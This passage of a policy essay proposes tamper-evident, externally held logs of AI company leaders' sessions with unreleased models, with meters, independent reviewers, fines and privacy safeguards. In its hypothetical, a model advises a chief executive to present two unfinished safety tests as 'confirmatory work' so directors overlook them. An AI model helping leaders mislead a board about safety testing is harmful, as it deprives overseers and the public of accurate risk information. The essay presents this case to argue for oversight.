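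The rule therefore has to require a second copy of each session, like the copies of messages that bankers' clients happened to have. The server would send each session to an outside custodian as it was recorded. Broker-dealers may now give the equivalent role to one of their own senior officers, but doing so here would defeat the purpose of keeping a copy outside the company.

An audit firm or a specialised trustee would have fewer conflicts of interest as custodian than a cloud company. Ansari discusses earlier work proposing that cloud companies keep records and verify compliance for regulators, since they run many of the computers involved. But several of them have invested in frontier developers or sell competing models, and some developers run their own data centres. The developer would pay for the custodian's service but would need the regulator's consent to dismiss it, just as Goldman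 Sachs needed the SEC staff's approval to dismiss its compliance consultant.

Even an outside copy of the log will lack any session that was never logged. One check would be to compare the log with a separate count of tokens, the small units of text that models process and that providers use for billing. If the servers processed 40 million tokens for the leaders' accounts in a month but the logged sessions add up to only 31 million, the company has to explain the other 9 million. There may be an innocent cause, such as an automatic test. The comparison proves little if one person controls both the count and the log, so different teams should run them and the custodian should receive both.

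Better technical proof may come later. Some processors can certify which software they ran, in a form outsiders can check. Ansari found that none of the four providers offered this for ordinary requests to their models, and expects building it into commercial AI services to take two or three years.

### Who reads the log

Finance had examiners long before the texting cases, but there are almost none for AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for regulation and found that most of what the proposed system would need, including the institutions to assess developers, did not yet exist. Passing a law would not change that immediately, because a new regulator would have to hire people who understand both AI systems and corporate misconduct, and would compete for some of them with the companies it inspects.

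Private auditors could do part of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes auditors working inside the company under confidentiality obligations, using company devices and secure rooms. It also suggests that a certificate should lapse or be reviewed when the conditions behind it change. An auditor's approval of a logging system would therefore need review whenever the company changed how the system worked.

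Routine inspections should mostly check whether the log is complete. An examiner would check the list of covered people, compare the meter with the log and read every entry that records a change to the logging. To read the sessions, the examiner would have to state a reason. This is narrower than the SEC's power to examine a registered firm's records, partly because the material is more personal and partly because the law may require it. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Securities firms accept wide inspection powers as part of a long-regulated business, but AI developers could argue that they have never accepted such powers.

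Seniority is again a problem in day-to-day supervision, because nobody inside the company outranks the chief executive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team that checks the company's risk management and reports to the board, but warns that senior management can capture it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the evidence such a team should see, including unredacted board minutes and logs of queries to the systems that serve customers. The list would also have to include records of leaders' sessions with unreleased models.

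A more pessimistic article in Lawfare reports a scholar's view that no internal team will survive unless something in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. As evidence, it says that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board. People leave for many reasons, so the departures do not prove the point, but they suggest that safety staff depend heavily on the leadership's support.

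The reviewer of leaders' sessions should therefore answer to independent directors, and the chief executive should have no say over the reviewer's pay or dismissal. A controlling founder can sometimes replace the directors. In that case, only the custodian and the regulator are outside the founder's control, so the reviewer should have a right to contact them directly.

The reviewer will probably need AI to sort the sessions. *Who Audits Whom* warns that two AI systems built on the same model may share blind spots, so their agreement amounts to one opinion. A reviewer who screens an executive's sessions with the company's own model is also relying on software that the executive's staff trained. A model from another developer would be better if the company can run it securely on its own computers.

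### Fines that a large developer would notice

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. The SEC's largest fine in the off-channel cases, $125 million, is about 0.007 percent of that, equivalent to $71 for a household with $1 million. It is also only about 0.15 percent of the $81 billion in cash the company had just raised. The $3.4 billion that the SEC and the CFTC together collected from the whole industry is about 0.2 percent of the company's value.

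A maximum fine based on revenue would rise as the companies grow. At 1 percent, a developer with $20 billion of annual revenue would face a fine of up to $200 million for failing to keep its leaders' records. Europe's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3 percent, though for breaches of different duties. The regulator should also publish how it sets each fine, which the SEC never did.

Even large fines fall on shareholders, so the rule also needs consequences for the leaders involved. The simplest would be to suspend a leader's access to unreleased models. Another would be to require a second person's approval before a leader could use the most sensitive versions. Delaney et al. and Banerjee and Aarne both recommend this control for sensitive operations. Either consequence would be a real inconvenience to someone who relies on these models every day, however rich they are.

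An AI rule should also give leaders a duty of their own. The SEC's rules make them liable only for helping the firm break its duty. The AI rule would forbid a covered person from knowingly disabling, altering or bypassing the log, or telling someone else to do so. A specific duty would leave less room for dispute than existing law. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone who tampered with the log before any investigation began intended to obstruct one, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that courts have not tested whether the main US anti-hacking law applies to employees who tamper with models through access they legitimately have.

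Leaders could also certify each year that they know of no gap in their own logs. Like the bankers' attestations, this would probably prevent little, but it would make a later lie easier to prove.

### One request, from prompt to regulator

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in revenue and a new model that only its staff can use. The safety team has finished ten of its twelve tests, and a rival is about to launch a competing product. On the evening of 2 March, the chief executive asks the unreleased model for a two-page memo advising the board to approve a release on 1 April. The chief executive then asks how to present the two unfinished tests so that the directors will not dwell on them. The model suggests moving them to an appendix and calling them "confirmatory work", and the chief executive does so.

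The server opens a log entry in the chief executive's name before the model answers. By the end of the session, the entry contains both requests, both drafts, the model version and the times. The custodian receives its copy within minutes. The chief executive can read the entry but cannot change or delete it.

Screening software flags sessions about releases, safety tests, security settings and the board, and passes this one to the reviewer. The chief executive explains that directors prefer short memos and that nobody expected the last two tests to change anything. That may well be true, but the head of safety tells the reviewer that one of the tests is important because it measures whether the model can help people break into hospital networks. The reviewer sends the session to the independent directors before they vote, and they ask for that test first. In this version, most of the rule's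 benefit comes without any regulator, because the directors see the evidence while they can still act on it.

The reviewer might also miss the session or decide that it is harmless. Suppose the board relies on the memo and approves the release, and in August criminals use the model to attack several hospitals. The regulator opens an inquiry and asks the custodian for the leaders' sessions about the release. The custodian logs this and notifies the company, which has a few days to object to the disclosure of confidential legal advice. Investigators can then read the second request alongside the memo and the board minutes.

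From the log, they know what the chief executive wanted the directors to overlook. Without it, they would have a memo in which every statement was accurate, minutes recording a unanimous vote and a file showing two unfinished tests. They might suspect that someone had played down the tests, but would probably have to rely on the chief executive's memory to find out why.

The company has not broken the recordkeeping rule in either version, because the log is complete. The log is also evidence on whether the chief executive misled the board, which is a question for company law, and on whether the company misled the public about the model's risks, which is a question for state AI law.

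If the meter showed heavy use by the chief executive's account that evening but the log had no record of a session, the regulator could fine the company up to $200 million without proving what the chief executive had asked. To penalise the chief executive personally, it would have to prove that the chief executive knew about the gap and helped to cause it. The obvious evidence would be the log of changes to the logging system and testimony from the engineers who run it.

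### Objections to recording leaders' use

Executives may ask AI models about illnesses, marriages and colleagues they dislike. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a model's training does, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. The rule can reduce the intrusion by covering only the company's internal systems and work accounts. Executives can then ask a public model personal questions from a personal account, just as a banker may text a spouse from a private phone. Personal material that still ends up in the log should stay unread unless a reviewer or investigator has a reason to open that session.

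The loss of candour is a harder objection to answer. Like the JPMorgan employees who wanted to comment more freely, a chief executive may hesitate to explore an unpopular idea with a model if a regulator might read the exchange. Some good ideas and useful second thoughts would be lost. A sealed log that opens only under fixed conditions could reduce the problem but not remove it. Leaders could still think aloud, unrecorded, with colleagues who can object or testify later.

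Lawyers will object that the log would contain privileged material, meaning confidential exchanges with a lawyer for legal advice. Brokers must already keep emails to their lawyers that fall within the rule, but they can usually withhold them from examiners. An AI company could do the same, with an independent lawyer settling disputed claims. The statute would also need to state that sending a copy to the custodian does not waive privilege, because sharing legal advice with an outsider normally can. An executive's questions to a model are much less likely to be privileged if no lawyer is involved.

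The companies' strongest practical objection is that the records could be stolen. A complete record of how leaders use unreleased models would contain product plans, research methods and perhaps weaknesses in the company's security. Keeping a copy outside the company gives spies a second target. Regulators are not safe custodians, since hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016. Developers are not safe custodians either. As Delaney and colleagues note, Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its security could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

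Several measures would limit the damage. The custodian could store the copy encrypted and keep the key elsewhere, so that a thief would have to break into two organisations. Auditors could read sessions on the company's premises, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, and take away only their conclusions. The log could leave out the model's weights and the most sensitive training code, and record only which files the leader opened. The remaining risk has to be weighed against what the company already stores, which normally includes the same secrets in its email, code and research notes. The log adds to that risk mainly by gathering the leaders' share of those secrets in one place.

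The records would be easier to store than to read. Suppose 50 covered people each hold 40 sessions a day, and each session is 100 kilobytes, or roughly 17,000 words. Five years of records would total about 365 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. AI agents that work for hours produce much more. If each of the 50 people generated a gigabyte a day, five years would take about 90 terabytes, still very little for a company that runs large data centres.

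Reading the records is different, because those 50 people would produce about 180,000 sessions a quarter. If a reviewer reads 200 at random and 1 percent of all sessions are improper, the chance of finding at least one is about 87 percent. If only one session is improper, the chance is about 0.1 percent. Random checks can therefore expose a habit but will almost never catch a single improper act. To catch one, investigators need screening software or a tip from someone inside the company, which they can check against the log. *Who Audits Whom* suggests limiting the burden by reserving tamper-evident storage for the records that matter most.

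Like the off-channel fines, the rule could be criticised for imposing liability without fault, since a company could lose an hour of its leaders' session records to a software error. The rule could treat short accidental gaps leniently if the company reported them promptly and the meter showed how much was missing. Delaney and colleagues similarly suggest that developers report employees' breaches of security rules whether or not anyone meant harm. To avoid another case like Qatalyst's, the rule would apply strict liability only to systems the company controls.

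The most troubling objection is that a government could abuse the records. A log of what AI executives ask their models would reveal their political views, their opinion of officials and their plans for dealing with regulators. An administration could search it for embarrassing material and use that to extract favours. Washington already puts pressure on these companies. Axios reported that it intervened twice in the early summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a related point about testing AI models for hidden loyalties. It says that every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, which has little incentive to look for loyalty to itself.

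A private custodian would hold the copy and release parts of it to the government only for a specific reason. A regulator that wanted to read sessions would have to name the people, dates and subject, and the company could object before a judge. The custodian would log every request, with yearly totals sent to Congress. Investigators would wait longer than SEC examiners do for a broker's emails, but in most cases the delay would do little harm, because nobody at the company could alter the custodian's copy in the meantime.
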